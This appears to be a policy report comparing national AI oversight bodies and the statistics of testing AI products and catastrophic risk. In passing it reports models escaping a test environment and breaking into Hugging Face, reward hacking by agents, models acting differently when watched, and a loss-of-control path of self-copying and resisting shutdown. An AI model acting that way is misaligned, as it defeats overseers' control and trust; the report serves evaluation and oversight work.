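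The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how much testing is enough, which the article leaves open. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models and a chapter on safety and security for those with systemic risk. A developer that signs the safety chapter describes in advance which levels of risk it will accept. Before releasing a model, it analyses four risks in particular (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and sends the AI Office a report. It should normally also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The deadline for a first incident report is two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

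Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign still have the underlying duties, and according to the European Union (2024), they must show the Commission another adequate means of complying. Signing does not give a company a presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard would provide. Until one exists, the Commission can accept a developer's promise to follow the code and still find that its tests were poor.

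### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the Commission. The European Union's *Article 88, EU AI Act* (2024) gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust that work to the Office. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

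For a tester, the power to obtain access probably matters more than the fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows European Commission officials to ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access the developer's own employees have. They can require the developer to turn off logging so that it cannot watch the tests. They can also appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts those experts have had with developers in the past year. In an urgent case, the Commission may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. UK AISI, which lost access to new American models for 17 days in September 2026, has none of these powers.

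The Commission has begun with the mildest of its powers. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Less than three weeks later, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

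One of those incidents also tested the reporting system. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet punish companies for ignoring it. The next such incident will be a fairer test of whether the law gets information to officials before companies publish it.

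The Office may also be too small to use its powers well. Days before those powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had told Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Either figure is less than half the number of technical staff at UK AISI. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In July, legislators added a sentence to the Act saying that the Office must have adequate resources, but gave no number. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of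 enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

### Where the EU's two tracks meet

A developer's duties for its model continue after someone builds the model into a product, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An AI recruitment assistant can therefore fall under both sets of rules. If a start-up builds the assistant on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the assistant. If the model's developer or a company in the same group sells the assistant, the AI Office supervises both.

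The Digital Omnibus made the Office's control of such combined products exclusive and extended it to AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions apply where a specialist supervisor already exists or the use is sensitive, and they cover regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. National supervisors would oversee the bank's agent even without these exceptions, because the bank did not train the model.

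This arrangement makes investigations easier. If a recruitment assistant rejects women, the same officials can examine the assistant and its underlying model and order the company to fix whichever is at fault. But it assigns supervisors by corporate ownership, which has little to do with the harm a product might cause. Two assistants with the same model and the same bias could have different supervisors because different companies built them. A developer could also change its supervisor by selling a subsidiary.

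The European Union gave the AI Office and national authorities several ways to exchange information. The provider of a high-risk system under the AI Office's control reports serious incidents to the Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the provider's home country. A national authority that suspects such a provider of breaking the rules can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. Before the Office restricts or recalls a system, it must notify the authority in each market concerned. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain documents through market surveillance authorities. Article 88 also gives national authorities a way to reach the model evaluators, by letting them ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when they need help with their own work.

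These routes are more than most countries have, but four months is a long time for an AI product. The routes also depend on member states having a contact point, and some were slow to name one.

The Office will also have some work that resembles commercial assurance. When a combined product needs a third-party conformity assessment, the Office must have it done before the product goes on sale. It must entrust the test to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. Taxpayers cover most of the Office's other costs, although it can recover the cost of supervising a system from a company that breaks the rules.

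### An enforcer that also promotes AI

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) directed the Office from the start to enforce the coming law and also to "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI" for competitiveness and growth. The Office is part of the Commission's directorate for digital technology and follows that directorate's annual plan. Its operating money comes from the AI budget of the Digital Europe Programme.

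Four of the European AI Office's six units work on promoting AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists these as robotics, innovation policy, AI for social good, and health, alongside one unit for AI safety and one for regulation and compliance. The Office's new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, will advise on innovation and adoption as well as on testing models.

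Combining adoption support with evaluation can help, because staff who help companies adopt AI learn how those companies use it, and a small evaluation unit can use that knowledge. But the two purposes could conflict, since the same managers must report progress on adoption and decide whether to recall a popular model. The law offers some protection. The EU's Court of Justice can review the Office's decisions, and the Office must publish its findings of non-compliance for the systems it supervises. The Office has not yet had a major case in which the two purposes conflict.

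The delay to the high-risk rules is a smaller piece of evidence. On its page about the Office, the European Commission lists the Digital Omnibus among its initiatives to promote the development and adoption of AI. Missing standards were a real reason to postpone the rules, but the Commission evidently thought the delay would also help growth. The delay set back the assurance side, and legislators did not postpone enforcement against frontier developers.

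### Korea's two categories

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It promotes the AI industry and imposes safety and transparency duties, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the requirements into three tracks. Companies must be open about their use of generative or high-impact AI, developers of frontier models must meet safety rules, and companies with high-impact systems in sensitive fields have wider duties to manage them.

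Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, a company with a high-impact system must have a plan to protect users, a way for people to intervene, and records of its safety measures. It must also make an effort to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. A company with a "high-performance" system may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and report to the government. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the threshold for high-performance systems at 10²⁶ floating-point operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would count as a potential systemic risk in the EU but fall below the Korean threshold. A single product can belong to both Korean categories and carry both sets of duties, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

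South Korea was the first individual country to set safety duties for frontier AI. Its officials called them a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), but the EU's duties had applied since August 2025.

The biggest difference from the EU is that one Korean ministry runs both tracks. The Ministry of Science and ICT promotes the industry, classifies systems and enforces the rules, so it is clear which authority should receive a company's report. The ministry refused calls to suspend the duties but promised to enforce them flexibly (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). It also promised a grace period of at least a year for fines. According to AlgeriaTech, it can meanwhile investigate companies, order corrections and suspend an unsafe service. The highest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000),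 which is too small to deter a frontier developer, so the law's force comes from the power to suspend a service.

Companies do most of the testing under the Act and pay for it. Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute, evaluates models and studies their risks but cannot issue orders. The ministry oversees both the host institute and the companies, so the findings can readily reach the people who can act on them.

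### Institutes that advise regulators

Australia's institute covers both frontier risks and harms from AI in use. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefings from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, assigns one team to track both "upstream" risks and "downstream" harms. A second team tests advanced AI systems, a third advises agencies and regulators and deals with the intelligence services, and a fourth handles requests from the rest of government. The institute was to build its own testing laboratory for frontier AI by April 2026, but for harms in use it mostly collects evidence and passes it on.

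The institute has no statutory powers, does not enforce the law and does not advise the public. Existing regulators remain responsible for AI in their own fields and can use consumer protection, privacy, online safety and discrimination laws, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. The National AI Centre, a separate body, turns the institute's findings into practical guidance for businesses. A consumer regulator looking into the bank's agent could therefore ask the institute for technical help, but would have to bring the case itself.

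Of the designs in this comparison, Australia's does the most to get results to regulators. The fourth team's duties include tracking whether agencies carry out measures to reduce a risk, whereas most institutes publish a report and rely on the right official reading it. It is doubtful that the team can do this well, because the government provided only A$29.8 million (roughly £15 million) over four years for all the work of Australia's AI Safety Institute. As in Britain, access to models depends on agreements with developers. The institute says it has signed memorandums of understanding with frontier laboratories.

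France reached a similar mixture by linking existing bodies. In January 2025 the government announced INESIA, the national institute for evaluating AI and its security, without creating a new legal entity. Its four members are the cyber security agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a group of specialists that helps regulators examine digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for business steer it jointly. INESIA's tasks are to analyse systemic risks to national security, help put AI regulation into practice, and evaluate how well models perform.

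In principle, INESIA's federated structure answers several of the arguments for separate institutions. ANSSI can keep its secrets and LNE can keep its independence while both work on a common programme. The state pays for this through the budgets of bodies it already funds. PEReN gives regulators a technical adviser they know. INESIA itself cannot compel anyone, but the EU's AI Office enforces the rules on models in France, and French authorities will enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. The weakness of the federation is that each member has other work and its own superiors, so a joint project can easily come second.

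### Guidance and research without compulsion

Singapore assigns commercial assurance and catastrophic-risk work to different organisations, but some of the funding comes from the same sources. Its AI safety institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre opened in 2022 with S$50 million from the National Research Foundation and IMDA, the media and technology regulator. IMDA runs the assurance programme with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. Specialist firms did the testing in the foundation's pilot.

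The two kinds of work are less strictly divided than the institutions' separate locations suggest. The university institute wrote the guide to testing complete systems described in the first section, and such guidance is as useful for assurance as for research on frontier risk. IMDA is involved in both kinds of work, so methods can easily pass between them. Singapore's AI testing guidelines are voluntary, so IMDA's involvement does not make acting on a bad test result compulsory. Banks there answer to the Monetary Authority of Singapore under financial law.

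Japan has one institute for both subjects and requires little of companies. The institute sits within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry, and several other ministries take part in the institute's work. In September 2024 it published guides to safety evaluation and to red-teaming (testing by simulated attack). The evaluation guide covers fairness, privacy and explainability as well as misuse and security, so a company could use it for a product that poses no catastrophic risk. Following the guide is voluntary, and companies pay for their own tests. Under a 2025 law on promoting AI, the government can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the law contains no fines, so ministries must turn to older laws if a company ignores them.

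Canada differs from the others mainly in where its money goes. In November 2024, the government announced C$50 million over five years for its institute. Part of it funds university researchers through CIFAR, a research organisation, and another part pays for government-directed projects at the National Research Council. The university funding draws in scientists who would not join a ministry, but their results reach regulators only if someone in government passes them on. The institute cannot compel developers to cooperate, and a bill that would have regulated high-impact AI lapsed in January 2025.

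India also relies on universities. Its institute, announced in January 2025, follows a "hub and spoke" model in which a small centre coordinates work at academic and other partner institutions. It is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that funds both AI safety and the growth of the country's AI industry. The mission's November 2025 governance guidelines, which Hill (2025) mentions, encourage responsible adoption of AI. The institute has no enforcement powers, so sector regulators would have to act on anything its partners find.

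A body's formal mandate is a poor guide to what it has published. The AI Office has by far the strongest powers but has mainly published rules and guidance, while Singapore's institute has no powers and has published practical test methods. Several institutes have also tested models together through the international network. According to Australia's AI Safety Institute, those tests examined how AI performs in different languages and whether agents leak data or assist in fraud and cyberattacks.

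| Body | Formal mandate | Main published work |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Enforce rules on general-purpose models, evaluate models, supervise some systems, promote AI | Code of practice, guidelines, template for training-data summaries |
| Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | Enforce duties for high-impact and high-performance AI, promote the industry | Enforcement decree and guidelines |
| Korea's AI Safety Institute | Evaluate models and study risks | Joint tests |
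| Singapore AISI | Research and evaluation methods | Guide to testing systems, joint tests |
| IMDA and AI Verify Foundation | Tools and guidance for testing applications | Starter kit, report on the assurance pilot |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Test advanced AI, monitor harms, advise regulators | Joint tests |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Evaluation methods and guidance | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming, joint tests |
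| France's INESIA | Analyse national-security risks, support regulation, evaluate performance | Paper on planning evaluations, joint tests |
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | Fund and direct research | Paper on openness in evaluation, joint tests |
| India's AI Safety Institute | Coordinate research at partner institutions | Governance guidelines, from its parent programme |

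## What does testing a deployed AI product need from research?

Whichever office is responsible for AI assurance, somebody has to test the product, and the methods for doing so are less settled than the laws. An auditor who examined the British bank's customer-service agent would work through eight steps:

1. State the claim, for example that the agent misstates a fee in fewer than 3% of dialogues.
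2. Describe who will use the agent, and in what setting.
3. Choose the types of failure to look for.
4. Build test cases.
5. Score the agent's answers.
6. Estimate how uncertain the result is.
7. Decide whether the agent is good enough to release.
8. Monitor it after release.

The arithmetic in the sixth step is old and reliable, but it can't correct for a bad test, and almost every other step contains a problem that researchers have not solved.

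### Turning a claim into something to count

The bank wants to claim that its agent is reliable, but an auditor can only count events such as wrong fees. Construct validity is how well a test measures what people take it to measure. A reliability test with only questions about overdraft fees would have poor construct validity, because an agent could pass it and still invent refund rules.

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme studies what happens when people use AI applications. According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The pilot had three scenarios: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal around someone's diet, and planning a trip. NIST (2025) used these as harmless stand-ins for serious tasks. A plot twist represents private or dangerous information, and a bad travel route represents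 any falsehood that a model states with confidence. This makes testing cheap and safe, but it is an open question whether a chatbot that can avoid revealing the end of *Friends* would also avoid revealing a customer's account balance.

Testers examined the applications with scripted prompts, with red teaming, and in field tests where people used them for realistic tasks. *Branching Out* (2025), a paper on the scoring method, gives the number of field testers as 19. NIST combined expert annotators' judgements with the testers' questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published three examples:

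| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns readers not to compare the applications with one another, because each did a different task. But a single application's scores also differed between the scripted prompts and the field test. The meal planner did worst on the script and best in the field, and the television application did the opposite. Part of the gap arises because the field scores included questionnaires, which nobody filled in for the scripted prompts. Even on the annotators' judgements alone, the meal planner's score fell from 6.30 on the script to 3.56 in the field (lower is better).

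The scripts were very short, with eight prompts for the meal planner, including a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", and three for the television application. In all three examples the overall score equals the worst score among the three levels, so the meal planner's overall 6.30 depends entirely on its script. NIST published no margins of error for these scores and lists the treatment of uncertainty as future work. The pilot is good evidence that a script and a field test can give opposite impressions of a product, but it doesn't show which impression is correct.

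NIST also matched its questions to the quality it wanted to measure only after the testing. It intends to do this at the design stage in future, which should help, because a researcher who picks the evidence afterwards may end up measuring whatever the questionnaire covered. Better timing will not fix some of the questions, because testers may be unable to judge the answers they receive. NIST asked field testers how accurate the information was, but a traveller who does not know the bus routes can't tell, and a bank customer may be as pleased with a polite answer that gives the wrong fee as with a correct one.

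### Whose failures, and which ones

Participants in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025, found it hard to decide what to test. AI Verify Foundation reports that most were interested in accuracy and robustness, their industry's rules, and content safety. Twelve of the 17 applications were for internal users, and the number in which a person remained involved in the work was also twelve. The pilot is therefore weaker evidence about products like the bank's agent, which would talk to the public unsupervised.

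An average over all customers can hide a group that the agent serves badly. In a later Singapore test, the firm Vulcan tried an internal chatbot at Kasikorn Business Technology Group, the technology arm of a Thai bank, in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters. AI Verify Foundation (2026) lists this test among 13 recent cases. Language is one of the easier differences to test, because a tester can rewrite the same question. Age, disability and money trouble are much harder, because the bank may have no record of them and a tester who invents "elderly" customers may only be testing a stereotype. Auditors need ways to measure such differences without collecting much sensitive information.

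### Realistic test cases

Testers in the Singapore pilot mostly wrote their own test cases for the product they were testing. Few used ready-made benchmark questions, except to check content safety in applications for the public. AIDX, a start-up that tested an application for the health-technology agency Synapxe, concluded that fixed test sets miss how much real applications depend on context (AI Verify Foundation, *AIDX x Synapxe*, 2025).

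Changi Airport hired two testers for AskMax, a chatbot for travellers. *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) describes how PRISM Eval attacked the chatbot automatically to map its response patterns, while Guardrails AI used synthetic prompts to simulate its users. Simulation is cheap and can cover situations that have not happened yet, but simulated customers may write too well. A model asked to play a worried customer tends to produce complete sentences about a single problem, whereas real people paste in parts of documents, such as bank statements, and change the subject.

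Real conversations would be better test data than synthetic ones, but a new product has none, and transcripts from human call centres are an imperfect substitute because people talk differently to machines. There is no generally accepted way to measure how closely a synthetic test set resembles the conversations a product will handle, so the auditor's 1% failure rate may not hold for real customers.

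Developers may also train on public test questions, even by accident, which raises a model's score without improving its work. In July, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation to try to prevent this. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset with a task, and model providers submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment, then publishes each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. A bank could in principle supply anonymised dialogues and learn how the leading models handle them.

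The programme is still far from that. It began with three tests and results from one model, and according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* the first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks and datasets in four phases, whose timing depends on its capacity and on how many people take part. Even then the programme will test models, so the bank would have to test its finished agent separately. Because the questions are hidden, outsiders also cannot check whether they are realistic.

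### Graders that make mistakes

The two most common graders of the answers in the Singapore pilot were people and other AI models, which developers call "LLMs-as-judges" (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots). AI Verify Foundation concluded that human review alone will not scale, but that AI graders need careful design and calibration against human judgement.

When a product rarely fails, even a small error rate in the grader can greatly inflate the measured failure rate. Suppose the bank's agent misstates fees in 1% of dialogues, and an AI grader catches 90% of the bad dialogues but wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. The grader will flag 0.9% of all dialogues correctly and 1.98% wrongly, for a total of about 2.9%. The measured failure rate is almost three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flagged dialogues are fine.

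An auditor who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the observed rate, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here, (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) gives the true rate of 1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the auditor believed that rate was 1% instead of 2%, the same calculation would give 2.1%. People would have to check a large number of good answers to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, since four false alarms in 200 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.8% to 5%. Error rates measured on one product may not hold for another, or after the grader's own model changes, and this is one of the more useful problems for researchers to study.

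Human judgement is not fully reliable either. NIST lists uncalibrated judgements for part of the ARIA annotation. In that part, annotators were asked 741 times whether an application had broken its rules, and 111 times (15%) they could not tell. Expert help can also be hard to get. The consultancy SoftServe had trouble getting continued help from specialists to test small improvements to an application at Changi General Hospital, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025). It recommended that the application cite the source text for each fact, which makes a reviewer's work easier.

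Agents that take many steps are harder to grade than chatbots. If handling a disputed card payment takes 20 steps, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete only about 82% of disputes without an error (0.99^20). That calculation assumes errors are independent, and they usually aren't. An agent may notice a mistake and repair it, or one early misunderstanding may cause errors in the steps that follow. The auditor therefore has to test whole tasks, preferably in a copy of the bank's systems with fake accounts.

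Testers need to grade the steps an agent takes as well as its final result. An agent could refund the right sum after looking through another customer's account. It could also satisfy the checking software without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The AI Verify Foundation recommends testing intermediate points in an application and considers this necessary for agents. At the hospital, SoftServe found that an application's design can determine whether data from these points are available. A harder research problem is that an agent can often complete a task properly in many ways, so the auditor cannot simply compare its steps with an answer key.

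### What 500 dialogues can show

Suppose the auditor runs 500 independent dialogues, has people check every answer, and finds five wrong fees. The observed failure rate is 1%, but another 500 dialogues would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed rate p in n trials, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

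where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.01 and n = 500, the interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.3%. The upper limit is below 3%, so the bank's claim appears to hold.

Now suppose the auditor took ten dialogues from each of 50 customers. A customer with an unusual account may trigger the same mistake repeatedly, so a second dialogue with that customer adds less information than a dialogue with somebody new. Statisticians measure the similarity within a group by a correlation, ρ, and calculate a "design effect" of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of dialogues per customer. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the effective sample is 500 / 2.8, or about 179 dialogues.

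For a sample of that size, a 1% failure rate has an interval of roughly 0.3% to 3.8%, which no longer supports the bank's claim. The same can happen when a test generator produces ten versions of each question, so a report that gives only the total number of dialogues can make a test look much stronger than it was.

A perfect score leaves uncertainty about the failure rate too. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is about 3/n, which serves as a 95% upper bound. So 300 clean dialogues support a bound of 1%, and 3,000 support 0.1%. A bound of one in a million would take three million, so simple counting is of little use for very rare failures.

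Failure rates are less certain for small groups of customers. If 50 of the bank's 500 dialogues are with people who write in poor English, and the agent fails in none of them, its failure rate for that group could still be as high as 6%. Comparing groups takes even more data. The auditor would need about 2,300 independent dialogues from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the agent fails one group 2% of the time and another 1% of the time. Many audits that report "no significant difference" between groups will have been too small to detect one.

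All of these intervals account only for chance. They don't account for unrealistic test cases or a mistaken grader, so even a narrow interval can be an estimate of the wrong quantity.

### The decision, and what a certificate adds

Even with a sound interval for the failure rate, the bank has to decide what rate it can accept. Counting failures equally may hide the few that matter most, such as bad mortgage advice that could lead someone to lose their home, among minor ones such as a £5 error in a fee. The bank might also want to know how often its human staff make the same mistakes, but few firms measure this as carefully as they test a new AI product.

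The decision can fall between yes and no. SoftServe suggested that the hospital application attach a confidence score to each answer and send the low-scoring ones to a person. This helps only if wrong answers tend to get low scores, so the auditor has to test the scores too.

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 would instead cover the bank's management system for AI: whether the bank has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects problems. UKAS assesses the certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for bodies that certify management systems. In September 2025 seven certification bodies were close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and UKAS was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India.

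Good management makes a bank more likely to find and fix its agent's mistakes. But the standard sets no maximum failure rate. Two banks with the same certificate could have agents that fail in 0.1% and 10% of dialogues, so performance needs a separate test. BSI, for instance, sells a service that examines algorithms, models and datasets. The UK government reports that this service uses another standard, ISO/IEC 24027, to measure bias consistently.

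Singapore has chosen to develop performance testing, but the public learns much more about how firms test products than about how well the products work. Its pilot became the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a standing scheme in which specialist firms test live applications. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) explains that test results stay confidential between the deployer and the tester, although both must publish some details of their methods. Participants can choose not to involve regulators, and taking part doesn't lead to certification. By May 2026 the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications, apparently including the pilot's 17. Confidentiality probably helped to attract companies.

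The AI Verify Foundation has also begun to check the testers. In its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, it says it will examine firms' technical competence, finances and track record. Accreditation is free and must be renewed every 12 months. The foundation warns unusually clearly that a test does not cover later changes to the product or risks from connecting it to other companies' systems, and that the buyer remains responsible for any remaining risk.

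### Comparing one product with another

A customer choosing between two banks may not be able to tell from their audits which bank's AI agent makes fewer mistakes. One auditor may count "about £15" as a wrong fee while the other accepts it, and the two may also use different test customers and graders.

The more closely a test fits one business, the less it resembles anyone else's, and better statistics won't change that. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation gives every model the same data and metrics, while its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), named after "test, evaluation, verification and validation", offers organisations a four-stage method for designing an assessment around their own goals. A sensible compromise would be to require a common set of tasks for every bank's agent and add tests for each bank's own products.

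International standards could specify the common part. In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardise benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind. Different testers might still get different results from the same procedure. Measurement laboratories could check this in a familiar way, by sending the same frozen agent to several auditors, without telling them one another's results, and measuring how far the results differ. If the spread between auditors is larger than the difference between two banks' agents, customers should ignore the ranking. NPL's new measurement centre would be well placed to organise such trials.

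### After release

A test evaluates one version of a product. The bank's agent may change when the developer updates the model, the bank edits its documents, or someone adds a tool. A repair can also break something that used to work. Repeating the whole audit after every change would be slow and expensive, but a short set of repeat tests would detect only large changes. To have a good chance of noticing that an update raised the failure rate from 1% to 2%, the bank would need about 2,300 independent dialogues before the update and as many after it. Researchers cannot yet reliably tell which changes are harmless and which call for a full test.

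Monitoring real use helps, provided the bank knows how much use there was. Forty complaints after 4,000 dialogues suggest a much more common problem than forty after four million. Data on the amount of use are called exposure data, and driverless cars offer the best public example. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

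The reduction was 95% for crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo's figures imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo also has enough driving data to divide the results by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% lower than the human benchmark, but rear-end crashes were only 48% lower.

American regulators require operators of driverless cars to report crashes but not mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its own study. Waymo discloses its driverless mileage voluntarily. The institute also had crash reports from Cruise, Zoox and others, but without their mileage it could not work out how often their cars crash.

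Waymo's comparison still depends on choices the company made. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would shrink to roughly 74%, which is still large. Waymo says that its confidence intervals do not fully capture the uncertainty in the correction, and that it cannot adjust for the time of day. The human benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers, so it is right for judging Waymo's effect on road safety today but does not show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo explains these limits and publishes the data that others need to check its results.

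The independent study supports the main finding. Over about 50 million driverless miles, IIHS researchers found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The results varied widely by city. In San Francisco the overall reduction was only 35%, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Both figures can be right because they cover different years and kinds of crash. The researchers also had to decide which minor collisions an ordinary driver would have reported.

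Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. In November 2026, California regulators removed its cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" after repeated incidents in construction zones, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Hundreds of millions of miles of driving had provided strong evidence about city streets but very little about freeway construction zones. The bank would be in a similar position if it let its agent approve loans after a year of answering questions about fees without trouble.

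## What does assessing catastrophic risk need from research?

Waymo's record is informative because crashes happen often enough to calculate a rate. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, so testers of catastrophic risk have no such rate and cannot wait for one. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as what a model can do, how much it helps people and how well its safeguards hold. Researchers can now measure capability fairly well, but they are much less sure how to infer risk from it.

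### Why counting failures stops working

The 3/n rule requires three million clean trials for a failure rate of one in a million. Running that many is expensive but possible with short questions to a chatbot, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. It is not feasible with long tasks. UK AISI has let agents use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in one simulated cyberattack, and three million runs of that size would use 300 trillion tokens. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be far too high, because a model used a billion times a year would fail about a thousand times in that year.

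Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Observing one failure would take more than a million years of testing with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli also examined fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. For the six programs in their data, just finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

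A record without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the tester has no other reason to trust it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t), according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). A thousand hours without failure therefore give only even odds of a thousand more. To claim more than that, the tester needs strong grounds for confidence before the test begins, such as a simple design or long experience with nearly identical products, neither of which is available for a frontier model.

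Littlewood and Strigini give a similar formula for a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. With no other evidence, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). UK AISI has tested more than 30 models and none has caused a catastrophe, which gives about 31/32, or 97%, for the next one. The remaining 3% shows how little a short run of good outcomes can establish, and is not a forecast. Even 97% is a generous estimate, because the formula treats the models as alike when each new one can do more than the last.

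All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use. For catastrophic risk, the conditions that matter are rare and hostile, and millions of ordinary conversations might not include one skilled, patient person who wants a weapon. Instead of sending requests at random, such a person searches for one input that works and then reuses it, so testers have no stable failure rate to estimate. An AI model, unlike aircraft software, might also behave differently because engineers are watching.

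### Finding the hardest steps

Institutes therefore start by describing how a catastrophe could happen. In a biological attack, the attackers would have to plan, get materials, do the laboratory work and release what they had made before anyone stopped them. In a loss of control, a model might have to get money and computing power, copy itself to other machines and keep running while people tried to shut it down.

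Testers concentrate on the hardest steps of such a path because help with an easy step changes little. If an attack has three independent steps with success rates of 90%, 90% and 5%, the whole attack works about 4% of the time. A model that makes an easy step certain to succeed raises this only to 4.5%, but a model that raises the hard step's success rate to 50% makes the attack ten times as likely to succeed.

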